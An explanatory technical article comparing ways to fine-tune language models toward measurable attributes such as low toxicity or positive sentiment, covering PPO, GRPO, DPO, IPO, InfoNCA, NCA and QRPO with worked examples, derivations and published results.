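# Fine-tuning language models for measurable attributes with preference pairs or scalar rewards

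## What is being compared

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text, usually on narrower material and for a narrower purpose. One such purpose is to change a measurable property of the model's output, such as its toxicity, positivity, length, or adherence to a format the user requested. A classifier or a short program can score these properties without a person reading the text. Developers commonly use the score in one of two ways. They can treat it as a reward and train the model to increase it, or they can use it to decide which of two outputs is better and train on those comparisons. Both methods draw heavily on research on human preferences, and much of their vocabulary comes from it, which causes some confusion when a program does the scoring.

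### One task, two routes

One example task is continuing a prompt without toxic language. The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings for testing how readily a model produces toxic text. The model writes a continuation, and a classifier scores its toxicity. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) took this score from the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector that rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic), and set the reward to 1 minus the score. If continuation A scores 0.1 and continuation B scores 0.7, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, and training makes outputs like A more likely because their reward is higher.

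The other route starts from the same two continuations and scores. A is less toxic than B, so the training example consists of the prompt, A marked as better and B marked as worse. It does not include the scores, 0.9 and 0.3. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) built a dataset of this kind in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, sampled continuations from GPT-Neo 2.7B, and used a hate-speech classifier to label which continuation was better. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used the same classifier on prompts from the same collection, but used its output as a reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm.

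An *attribute* is a property of a text that a classifier, formula or program can score, and the *scorer* is whatever assigns the score. A *scalar reward* is one number per output, which the model is trained to increase. It may be the attribute score itself or a function of it, such as 1 minus toxicity. A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as better. If the mark comes from comparing their scores, with no human judgement, the pair is a *scorer-made pair*.

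### The objective both routes share

Raising the score cannot be the whole aim. A model could bring its toxicity close to zero by answering every prompt with the same bland sentence. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training, the *reference model*, and penalise the trained model for drifting away from it. Writing x for the prompt, y for the output, r for the reward, π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, the standard objective is to maximise

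> E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and the trained model's own outputs. The second contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], again over the trained model's own outputs. It equals zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the model's output can collapse onto a few high-reward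 answers. The general danger is called over-optimisation, in which the training score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

This objective has an exact solution, which both routes try to approach:

> π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by the *partition function* Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β makes the best model favor high-reward outputs more strongly. Suppose the reference model could write only continuations A and B, each half the time, and A had the higher reward. The best model would write A about 65% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 0.3, and 99.8% with β at 0.1.

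A language model can produce far too many outputs to sum over, so nobody can compute Z(x) directly. The training methods differ largely in how they get around this.

### Training on a score: PPO and GRPO

The scorer rates finished text, which consists of discrete tokens (words or fragments of words). Because the tokens are discrete, corrections can't pass smoothly from the score back through them to the model's weights. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, which needs only samples and their rewards. The best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games.

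1. The current model writes outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. The scorer rates each output, usually once, at the last token. The training code also charges a penalty at every token: β times the log-ratio between the current model's probability for that token and the reference model's.
3. A second network, the *value model* or critic, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* of a token measures how much better or worse things turned out than the value model estimated.
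4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits.
5. After a few passes over the batch, the code throws it away and samples a new one from the updated model.

The limits in step 4 come from a clip. PPO divides a token's new probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and the objective stops rewarding changes that move this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage started at 10%, the objective gives no further reward for raising its probability above 12% in that round. Schulman and colleagues tested several versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while removing the clip and every other restraint averaged −0.39, worse than random. These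 tasks used small networks to control robots, so the size of the effect may differ for language models, but the results show why PPO limits how much each round can change the policy.

The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both restrain how much the model changes. The clip restrains the change in each round, measured from the model that produced that round's samples, while the penalty restrains the total change from the reference model across all rounds.

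PPO's main drawback is the value model, which is typically about as large as the language model being trained. It is also hard to train, because it must make an estimate at every token, while the scorer gives a reward only at the end of the output. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of outputs (64 in that work), and the scorer rates them all. The training code subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the output as its advantage. The clipped update is the same as in PPO, except that the KL term is directly in the loss instead of the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists GRPO among several recent methods that omit the value model,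 or critic, to save memory and computation.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards. For example, four continuations with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 have an average of 0.7 and advantages of about 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. If the differences are ten times smaller, with rewards of 0.72, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.66, the advantages are exactly the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because the advantages come out larger when the rewards in a group are close together. GRPO therefore takes in scalar rewards but uses them only to compare outputs for the same prompt, which makes it closer to training on pairs than the label "reward-based" suggests.

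### Training on pairs: Bradley–Terry, reward models and DPO

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how a preference relates to an underlying reward. Nearly all of this work uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

> P( A is preferred to B ) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The logistic function σ turns a reward gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large gap into near certainty. For the two continuations above, the gap of 0.6 gives A a 65% chance of winning the comparison. Human judges might well split roughly this way, but a program that compares 0.9 with 0.3 will pick A every time. This difference affects when the two routes lead to the same model.

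In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and developers train a *reward model* on their choices. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this is often the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the other, its loss is

> −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

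The loss falls as the reward model scores the preferred output further above the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Once trained, the reward model replaces the classifier in step 2 of PPO, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

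> r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The awkward Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so when one reward is subtracted from the other, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for preferences that contains only the two language models, and putting the model in training in the place of π\* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

> −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

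The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the preferred output has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected output. Multiplied by β, each acts as an *implicit reward*, meaning the reward for which the current model would be optimal. The logistic function turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the observed label, and the minus log makes the loss small when that probability is high. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1, each label has probability one half, and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

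β keeps its role as the price of drift. To reach a difference of 2 inside the logistic function, the two log-ratios must move apart by 2 if β is 1, and by 20 if β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets the model travel further before a pair counts as settled.

The gradient of this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the model's current ordering is. Each pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to about 0.02 once the preferred output leads by 4 in implicit reward, leaving the pair with little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting important because the language model could degenerate without it. The procedure needs no value model and no sampling during training, and its code looks much like code for training a classifier.

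### Three choices that often travel together

Published comparisons of PPO and DPO usually involve several differences, though they tend to present them as one. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that the field's labels show whether the reward is explicit or implicit and whether it came from preferences, but not what kind of data the algorithm needs. For measurable attributes, three choices matter.

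*Score or pair* is the form of the signal that the update receives.

*Offline or online* describes where the training samples come from. Offline training uses a fixed set of outputs collected beforehand, while online training uses fresh outputs from the model as it changes. PPO and GRPO are online by design. DPO was originally offline, but its loss doesn't require offline data. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an online version by Guo and colleagues, in which the current model writes two responses at each step and a second language model picks the better one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) used a similar loop, with several candidates per prompt and a language model supplying the labels.

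The remaining choice is whether people or a scorer judge the responses. A language model that picks between two responses falls between these options. It is inexpensive and automatic like a scorer, but it returns a preference that isn't based on a known score.

The least familiar combination is offline training on scores, which needs no pairs, only prompts, outputs and a reward for each output. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) uses data in this form, on the grounds that logs of real use seldom contain two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is again the obstacle, because it doesn't cancel when there is only one output. Estimating it by sampling is infeasible in some cases. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.1 and rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Their method,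 QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's outputs for that prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the original scores, which gives Z(x) a simple exact value. The model can then learn from single scored outputs by ordinary regression.

| Method | Signal in the update | Source of samples | Judge |
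|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on a classifier's score | Score | Current model | Scorer |
| PPO on a reward model learned from human pairs (classic RLHF) | Score, itself learned from pairs | Current model | People, through the reward model |
| Offline DPO | Pair | Fixed set | People or a scorer |
| Online DPO | Pair | Current model | Usually a language model or a scorer |
| Offline training on scores | Score | Fixed set | A scorer, or people who give ratings |

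The words "reward" and "preference" are not enough to identify a method's training signal or where it came from, and the row for classic RLHF is an example. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) calls PPO "reward-based" and DPO "reward-free", which is a fair description of how they work. But when PPO runs on a reward model, it maximises a scalar reward that was learned from preferences, so the method is also preference-based. DPO fits an implicit reward, and when it is trained on pairs made by a scorer, it involves no human preferences despite its name.

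Offline DPO and PPO on a classifier's score differ in both the form of the signal and the source of the samples, so comparing them cannot show which difference made one perform better. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) trained models on tasks with and without checkable answers, and found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well and both clearly beat offline DPO. In that comparison, drawing pairs from the current model instead of a fixed set mattered much more than replacing online pairs with online scores. The tasks did not include toxicity or sentiment, so this result is a reason to interpret PPO-against-DPO comparisons cautiously, but it does not settle what explains them.

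### Why measurable attributes, and how to keep score

Most work on preference training concerns qualities such as helpfulness, for which no one has the true score. Researchers instead ask people or a strong language model which of two outputs is better, so the evaluation is as uncertain as the training signal. With a measurable attribute, the experimenter chooses a scorer and treats its score as the truth for the experiment. One method can train on the score directly and another on pairs made from it, and the experimenter can then evaluate both against that score. Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in this way, which also let them give PPO the true reward instead of a learned one, to see how much its performance depended on errors in the reward model.

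The design goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early work on RLHF for language, which used a sentiment model as a "mock labeler" before moving on to human judgements. The design tests how well a method optimises a given score, but not whether the score is accurate. A toxicity classifier, for example, may measure toxicity poorly. *Dr. Post-Training* guards against one form of this problem by evaluating with a second classifier, independent of the one that supplied the reward.

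A method is better judged by its *reward–KL frontier*, the highest average reward it reaches at each level of KL divergence from the reference model, than by average reward alone. Any method can raise its average reward by moving further from the reference model. In the example with continuations A and B, the best possible model at β = 1 has an average reward of 0.69 at a KL divergence of 0.04. At β = 0.3 it reaches 0.83 at a divergence of 0.33, and at β = 0.1 it reaches 0.90 at 0.68. Plotted with divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, these points lie on a rising curve that flattens out. No training method can land above this curve, and a method that lands below it has earned less reward than was possible at the same divergence.

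With a real model, tracing the curve requires running the same method many times. Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with four target divergences and DPO with four values of β, and made 22 runs across all the methods they compared. They measured average reward and divergence on test prompts after every 100 training steps. The 2019 work had already included a similar plot, which compared its PPO results with a sampling estimate of the best reward attainable at each divergence. It reported that models allowed to diverge further earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

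Papers also differ in how they summarise the frontier. Amini and colleagues pool the results of two methods, keep the points that no other point beats on both reward and divergence, and report what percentage of these points came from each method. A figure of 100% means that one method supplied every point on the frontier, but its lead could be large or within the noise between two random seeds.

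## What a preference pair keeps and loses of a score

PPO on a classifier's score and DPO on pairs have the same optimal model, π\*, but both reach it only if the pairs carry enough information about the rewards. Human judges supply some of that information because they disagree more when two outputs are close. A program's labels record which output scored better but not by how much.

### Deriving the shared optimum

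The proof that π\* is the best model is short, and Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give it in full. Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Dividing the objective by β and writing both terms as one sum over outputs gives

> E[ r(y) ] / β − KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σ π(y) · log[ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / π(y) ]

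By the definition of π\*, the numerator inside the logarithm equals Z · π\*(y). Substituting this and multiplying by β again gives

> E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The term β log Z is the same for every model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the only model that maximizes the objective. For any other model, the objective is lower by β times that model's KL divergence from π\*.

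Suppose the reference model can write only three continuations of a prompt: A, B and C. The reward is 1 minus toxicity, and β is 0.2.

| Continuation | Toxicity | Reward | Reference probability | Probability under π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.679 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.317 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

Expected toxicity falls from 0.235 to 0.069, almost entirely because the model stops writing C. A and B have almost equally low toxicity, and the best model, π\*, keeps both. A model that always wrote A would lower toxicity to 0.05, but its KL divergence would be 0.69 instead of 0.21. Its objective value would be 0.811, compared with 0.889 for π\* and 0.765 for the reference model.

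For two outputs of the same prompt, Z cancels as it did in the derivation of DPO:

> log[ π\*(A)/π₀(A) ] − log[ π\*(B)/π₀(B) ] = ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

We call the left-hand side the *margin* of A over B. The best model has a margin of 0.25 for A over B and 4.25 for A over C. The margins determine the whole model, because the probabilities must add up to one.

Pairs therefore lose nothing important by dropping the overall level of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount set by the prompt produce the same Bradley–Terry preferences and the same best model. They also show that, under mild assumptions, every such family of reward functions contains one that a language model can express as β times its log-ratio to the reference model. So in principle, DPO is not restricted by its lack of a separate reward model. The pairs do need to preserve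 the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards.

### When the two routes agree

DPO and direct maximisation of a score lead to the same model under four conditions:

1. The labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, with the attribute score as the reward.
2. The pairs cover all the outputs that matter.
3. The model is flexible enough to represent π\*.
4. Training finds the exact optimum, with enough data to make sampling error negligible.

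Azar and colleagues show that DPO and two-stage RLHF (a reward model first, then reinforcement learning) agree whenever the reward model's loss has a finite minimum, even if the preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry. But the two methods then agree on the reward that best fits the labels, which may not be the scorer's.

### A scorer that never disagrees with itself

Under Bradley–Terry, A should beat B in 51% of comparisons and C in 70%. The log-odds of the unrounded percentages are the reward gaps, 0.05 and 0.85, and dividing these by β gives the correct margins. If a scorer always marks the less toxic continuation as better, both percentages become 100%.

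Changing B's score shows what the pairs lose. If B's toxicity were 0.89 instead of 0.10, the scorer would still rank A above B and B above C, so the pairs would be the same. But the best model would now write A 98.6% of the time and B less than 1% of the time. No training method can produce the best model in both cases from these labels alone. Pairs from other prompts can help the model recognise which kinds of text tend to lose, but they also contain only rankings.

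DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so the pair with a toxicity gap of 0.05 affects the first update as much as the pair with a gap of 0.85. If the data contain each of the three possible pairs once and the model can adjust each continuation separately, the first step raises A, lowers C by the same amount and leaves B halfway between them, even though B is only slightly more toxic than A.

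The training also has no natural stopping point. If the label is always the same, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so no finite margin is optimal. Azar and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry predicts a preference of 100% only when the reward gap is infinite. With an infinite gap, the formula for π\* gives the losing output zero probability whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer limits drift.

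They expect the same problem with human labels when data are scarce. If people prefer one output 80% of the time and the dataset holds three independent judgements, there is about a 50% chance that all three favour that output, which makes the observed preference 100%. They argue that two-stage RLHF may suffer less because in practice the reward model underfits such labels and gives finite rewards. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

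With a toxicity classifier, the problem comes entirely from converting scores to labels. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so PPO on the score has a finite optimum for any positive β. A developer who prefers pairs could make the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model again by drawing each one at random, with A winning 51% of its comparisons with B. This is valid but wasteful, because it would take about 6,400 draws for the preference for A to be two standard errors from an even split.

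The 51% is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying the rewards and β by ten leaves the best model unchanged, but the Bradley–Terry percentages become 62% and 99.98%. With human judges, such percentages reflect how much the judges disagree, but with a classifier they depend on the units the developer chose for the reward.

### IPO's finite margin

Azar and colleagues propose *identity preference optimisation* (IPO) as a remedy. Their general objective rewards a model according to an increasing function of the probability that its output wins a comparison. Under Bradley–Terry, DPO and RLHF correspond to using the log-odds of winning, which has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases the reward slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. IPO uses the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

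The result is a simple regression. Writing h for the margin of the preferred output over the rejected one, and τ for the weight that DPO calls β, the loss for a pair is proportional to

> ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

The factor of one half arises because the derivation counts each comparison twice, once as a win with a target of 1/τ and once, in reverse, as a loss with a target of 0. The best single value for both is the midpoint, 1/(2τ). Unlike DPO's loss, this one rises if the margin exceeds that value.

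Azar and colleagues tested the idea on problems with a few options and no language model. When one of two options always wins and the reference model picks each half the time, IPO's optimal policy chooses the winner 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. DPO's always chooses it, whatever τ is. They then trained on three strictly ordered options, with each pair appearing once, which is the kind of data a scorer would produce for A, B and C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on the top option for every τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when τ was larger.

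IPO keeps the margin finite but doesn't recover the size of the score gap. At τ = 0.2 its target is 2.5 for every pair, but based on the toxicity scores, the margin should be 0.25 between A and B and 4.25 between A and C. IPO also can't meet all three targets at once, because the margin of A over C must equal the sum of the other two. If the pairs are equally common, the margins that minimize its loss are 1.67 for A over B, 1.67 for B over C and 3.33 for A over C.

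The resulting model writes A 89% of the time, B 10% and C 1%. Its expected toxicity is 0.066 at a KL divergence of 0.36. Maximising the score with β at 0.1 would give a toxicity of 0.063 at a divergence of only 0.25, which is better on both counts. IPO's model falls below the reward–KL frontier because it moves a lot of probability from B to A for a gain of 0.05. (ODPO, the variant from Amini and colleagues, attacks this weakness directly by putting the score gap into DPO's loss.)

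There is less evidence from language models. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, report that on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, IPO scored 7.45 and DPO 7.34 on MT-bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Both scored 90.6% on AlpacaEval, another automatically judged chat test. Ordinary training runs may stop before DPO's margins grow extreme, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting.

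### Outputs that the pairs leave out

The coverage condition fails for a more ordinary reason. A pair constrains the ratio between the probabilities of its two outputs but does not constrain the probability of any other output. Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs, only two of which appear in the data, so infinitely many models fit the data perfectly.

In the toxicity example, suppose that the pairs compare only A with B and that the labels do follow Bradley–Terry. The data then fix the ratio of A to B at 2.14, as in the best model. A model that writes A 34% of the time, B 16% and C 50% matches this ratio, yet its expected toxicity is 0.48, twice that of the reference model. DPO will not necessarily reach such a solution, but its loss does not rule it out.

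In real training runs, the margin can also grow while the probabilities of both outputs fall, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Chen and colleagues observed that the likelihood of preferred responses decreased under DPO. The lost probability must move to other outputs, and Matrenok and colleagues argue that these can be unlike anything in the dataset. They add that a pair gives a poor signal when both outputs are better than what the model currently writes, since the update still lowers the probability of one of them.

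A scorer makes poor coverage easier to fix, because it can label as many outputs as the developer wants to sample, including new ones from the current model. Human labels for the same outputs would take time and money at every round.

### When the model or the data fall short

The conditions on flexibility and exact training are the subject of Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They compare DPO with two-stage RLHF and measure both by the true reward minus the KL penalty. A class of models is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters gives the right answer. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, they find four cases:

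| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent π\*** | Both methods reach π\* | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better | Either may win |

In the bottom-right case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards. Online DPO can then beat both.

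If the developer takes the scorer as the truth, PPO on its score has a perfect reward model. Only the left-hand column then applies, and there reward maximisation never does worse than DPO. It has an advantage when the language model is limited, because DPO trains the model to classify pairs as well as possible. When the model can't fit every pair, the resulting compromise may not give the highest reward.

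Suppose, in a restricted version of the example, that the model can't tell B from C and can change their probabilities only in proportion. The best such model writes A 86.4% of the time. DPO, trained with correct Bradley–Terry labels on pairs sampled from the reference model, produces a model that writes A 85.5% of the time. DPO averages the percentages for A against B and A against C, then converts that average into a margin, whereas the objective averages the rewards. The results differ because the logistic function is curved. The gap is only 0.9 percentage points here, and Shi and colleagues prove that a gap can exist, not that it is usually large. They also show that online DPO can't always close it, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the reward objective.

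They also give a reason to expect language models to fall short more often than reward models of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished text, while a language model must generate each token before the rest exists, so its probabilities have to reflect the rewards of all the ways the reference model might continue. The probabilities it has to learn can therefore be complicated even when the reward is simple.

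Shi and colleagues consider two-token outputs and a reward that depends on only k of d features, with k much smaller than d. With n preference pairs, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce its squared error to the order of k log d / n. DPO's squared error can't fall below the order of d / n, because looking ahead to the later token makes its target depend on many features. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

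This comparison uses an estimator that directly limits the number of active features, which is generally hard to compute. The practical alternative has a guarantee of order √(k log d / n). DPO's lower bound applies once n reaches roughly d², where this guarantee is weaker than d / n. The theorem therefore shows that an advantage is possible, but doesn't establish one for the method a developer could easily run.

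The experiments are small but agree with the theory. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF with this true reward beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the language model's layers. When they gave RLHF a weak reward model and left all of the language model's layers trainable, online DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an explicit reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

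The theory probably overstates how well DPO performs on scorer-made pairs, because it assumes Bradley–Terry labels, which a scorer doesn't supply. It also overstates how well PPO performs, because it assumes exact optimisation, which finds the best model in the class. A real PPO run, with noisy samples and a limited number of updates, isn't guaranteed to find that model.

### Offline losses that use the scores

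A developer who has the scores can keep them without giving up DPO's simple offline training. Chen and colleagues do this with InfoNCA, a loss for datasets that contain K responses to each prompt and a score for each response. It replaces DPO's hard label with a share for each response:

> target share of response i = exp( rᵢ/α ) / Σⱼ exp( rⱼ/α )

The model's shares come from the same formula, with DPO's implicit rewards in place of rᵢ/α, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares. With two responses and α = 1, the target for A against B is 51% and the target for A against C is 70%. These are the Bradley–Terry probabilities, but the loss now uses them exactly, without random draws. With β = 0.2, the π\* of the example minimizes the loss.

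The temperature α controls how sharply the targets favour the higher score. At InfoNCA's optimum, αβ replaces β in the formula for π\*. As α approaches zero, the targets approach 100% and 0%, and with K = 2 the loss approaches DPO's. αβ approaches zero too, which gives another explanation of why DPO on a scorer's hard labels ends up with no effective penalty for drift.

InfoNCA still compares responses only with each other, so the likelihood of the best response can fall. Chen and colleagues' other loss, NCA, addresses this by in effect training the model to classify each response separately as coming from π\* or from the reference model. At the start of training, NCA raises a response's likelihood if its target share exceeds 1/K and lowers it otherwise. For A, B and C with α = 1, the shares are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18, so NCA raises the likelihood of A and B and lowers that of C, whereas DPO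 on the pair of A and B would push B down.

Chen and colleagues compared these losses with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions, each with four responses that GPT-4 had rated from 0 to 10. For DPO, they paired the best response to each instruction with one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Method | Responses per prompt | MT-bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
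| DPO | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| InfoNCA | 2 | 7.38 | 90.7 |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3 |

When InfoNCA and DPO used the same number of responses, using the scores made almost no difference. The gain came when InfoNCA used all four responses. Extra responses helped DPO less consistently. Pairing the best response with each of the others lowered DPO's MT-bench score to 7.22 but raised its AlpacaEval score to 91.6%. The scores may therefore matter mainly because they let one loss combine several responses sensibly.

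NCA had its clearest success on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, without using scores. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average across eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests from 24.5 to 35.7, while DPO raised it to 25.5. NCA raised a larger Mistral model's average from 56.3 to 57.9, while DPO lowered it to 50.1. The likelihood of the preferred responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. Since both methods used the same pairs, the benefit came from giving each response its own target.

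QRPO, from Matrenok and colleagues, also gives each response its own target. It replaces each reward with its quantile among the reference model's outputs, then trains β times the response's log-ratio to match that quantile minus β log Z. For quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, Z is β(exp(1/β) − 1). However, the quantiles don't preserve the gaps between the original rewards. In the example, A, B and C have quantiles of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, so A and B are further apart than B and C, even though A and B differ by 0.05 in toxicity and B and C by 0.80. Plain QRPO therefore optimises rank rather than toxicity itself, though a developer can reshape the quantiles with a further function and still compute Z.

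Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and REBEL. REBEL trains the margin to match the actual score difference divided by β, so it is the most direct test of whether the size of that difference matters. All three methods used the same scores, which came from the reward model ArmoRM for chat and from the share of tests passed for LeetCode programming problems. The chat figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the LeetCode figures are average pass rates for a Llama model that started at 20.9%.

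| Method | Use of the scores | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Order within a pair | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| REBEL | Difference within a pair | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | Quantile of each output | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

REBEL never clearly beat DPO, although it was trained on the size of the score differences, which DPO's labels leave out. Noise in ArmoRM's scores could explain the chat results but not the LeetCode result, where REBEL did worse than DPO even though the score was an exact count of passed tests. QRPO had the best results with Llama and was about level with DPO on Mistral's UltraFeedback runs. SimPO, which trains on pairs and adjusts for length, came close to QRPO on chat with Llama (49.2 and 47.0) but reached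 only 22.3 on LeetCode.

QRPO's lead is also weaker evidence that detailed scores help than it seems. On Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile from a single reference output, so the estimate could only be 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference, or 0 otherwise. Because this only records which response scored higher, QRPO's advantage on this dataset can't have come from a finer score. It more likely came from giving each response its own target.

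Matrenok and colleagues found that in the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses tended to have higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, even though ArmoRM's training had included a correction for length. The tendency was much weaker with QRPO and REBEL. The researchers conjecture that converting ArmoRM's scores to binary preferences discards the correction. This fits the result for REBEL, which used the score differences, but it fits QRPO's less well, because QRPO's signal on that dataset was also binary.

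## Sentiment control with known scores and with comparisons

Two sentiment experiments, from 2019 and 2023, trained language models both on a classifier's score and on comparisons made from that score. The same classifier scored the final outputs, so the results show how well each method optimised a known target. The models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 774 million parameters, very small by current standards. Their results seem to disagree. In 2019, training on the score worked slightly better than training on a reward learned from comparisons, while in 2023 DPO on comparisons beat PPO on the score.

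### Simulated judgements in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* begins with a task whose reward the OpenAI researchers already knew. The model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and wrote the next 24 tokens. The researchers trained a small classifier on Amazon product reviews to predict whether a text was positive, and used its log-odds as the reward. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the reward can still increase substantially when a text is already very positive. Raising the classifier's probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.41.

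In some runs PPO received this reward directly. In others, a simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score, a reward model learned from these picks, and PPO trained on the reward model. The method offers the labeller four continuations at a time, and the reward model's loss is

> −log[ exp( r(x, chosen) ) / Σ exp( r(x, yᵢ) ) ]

where the sum covers all four. With two continuations instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

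With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, PPO on the learned reward raised the classifier's score nearly as far as PPO on the classifier itself. These runs used the 124-million-parameter model, five random seeds and a target KL divergence of 8 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Early in training, the learned reward sometimes gave faster progress than the classifier's score. Direct training calls the classifier for every continuation, or 2 million times in a standard run, whereas even 60,000 queries cover only 240,000 continuations. This reduction matters a lot when a person has to answer each query, but very little when a classifier does.

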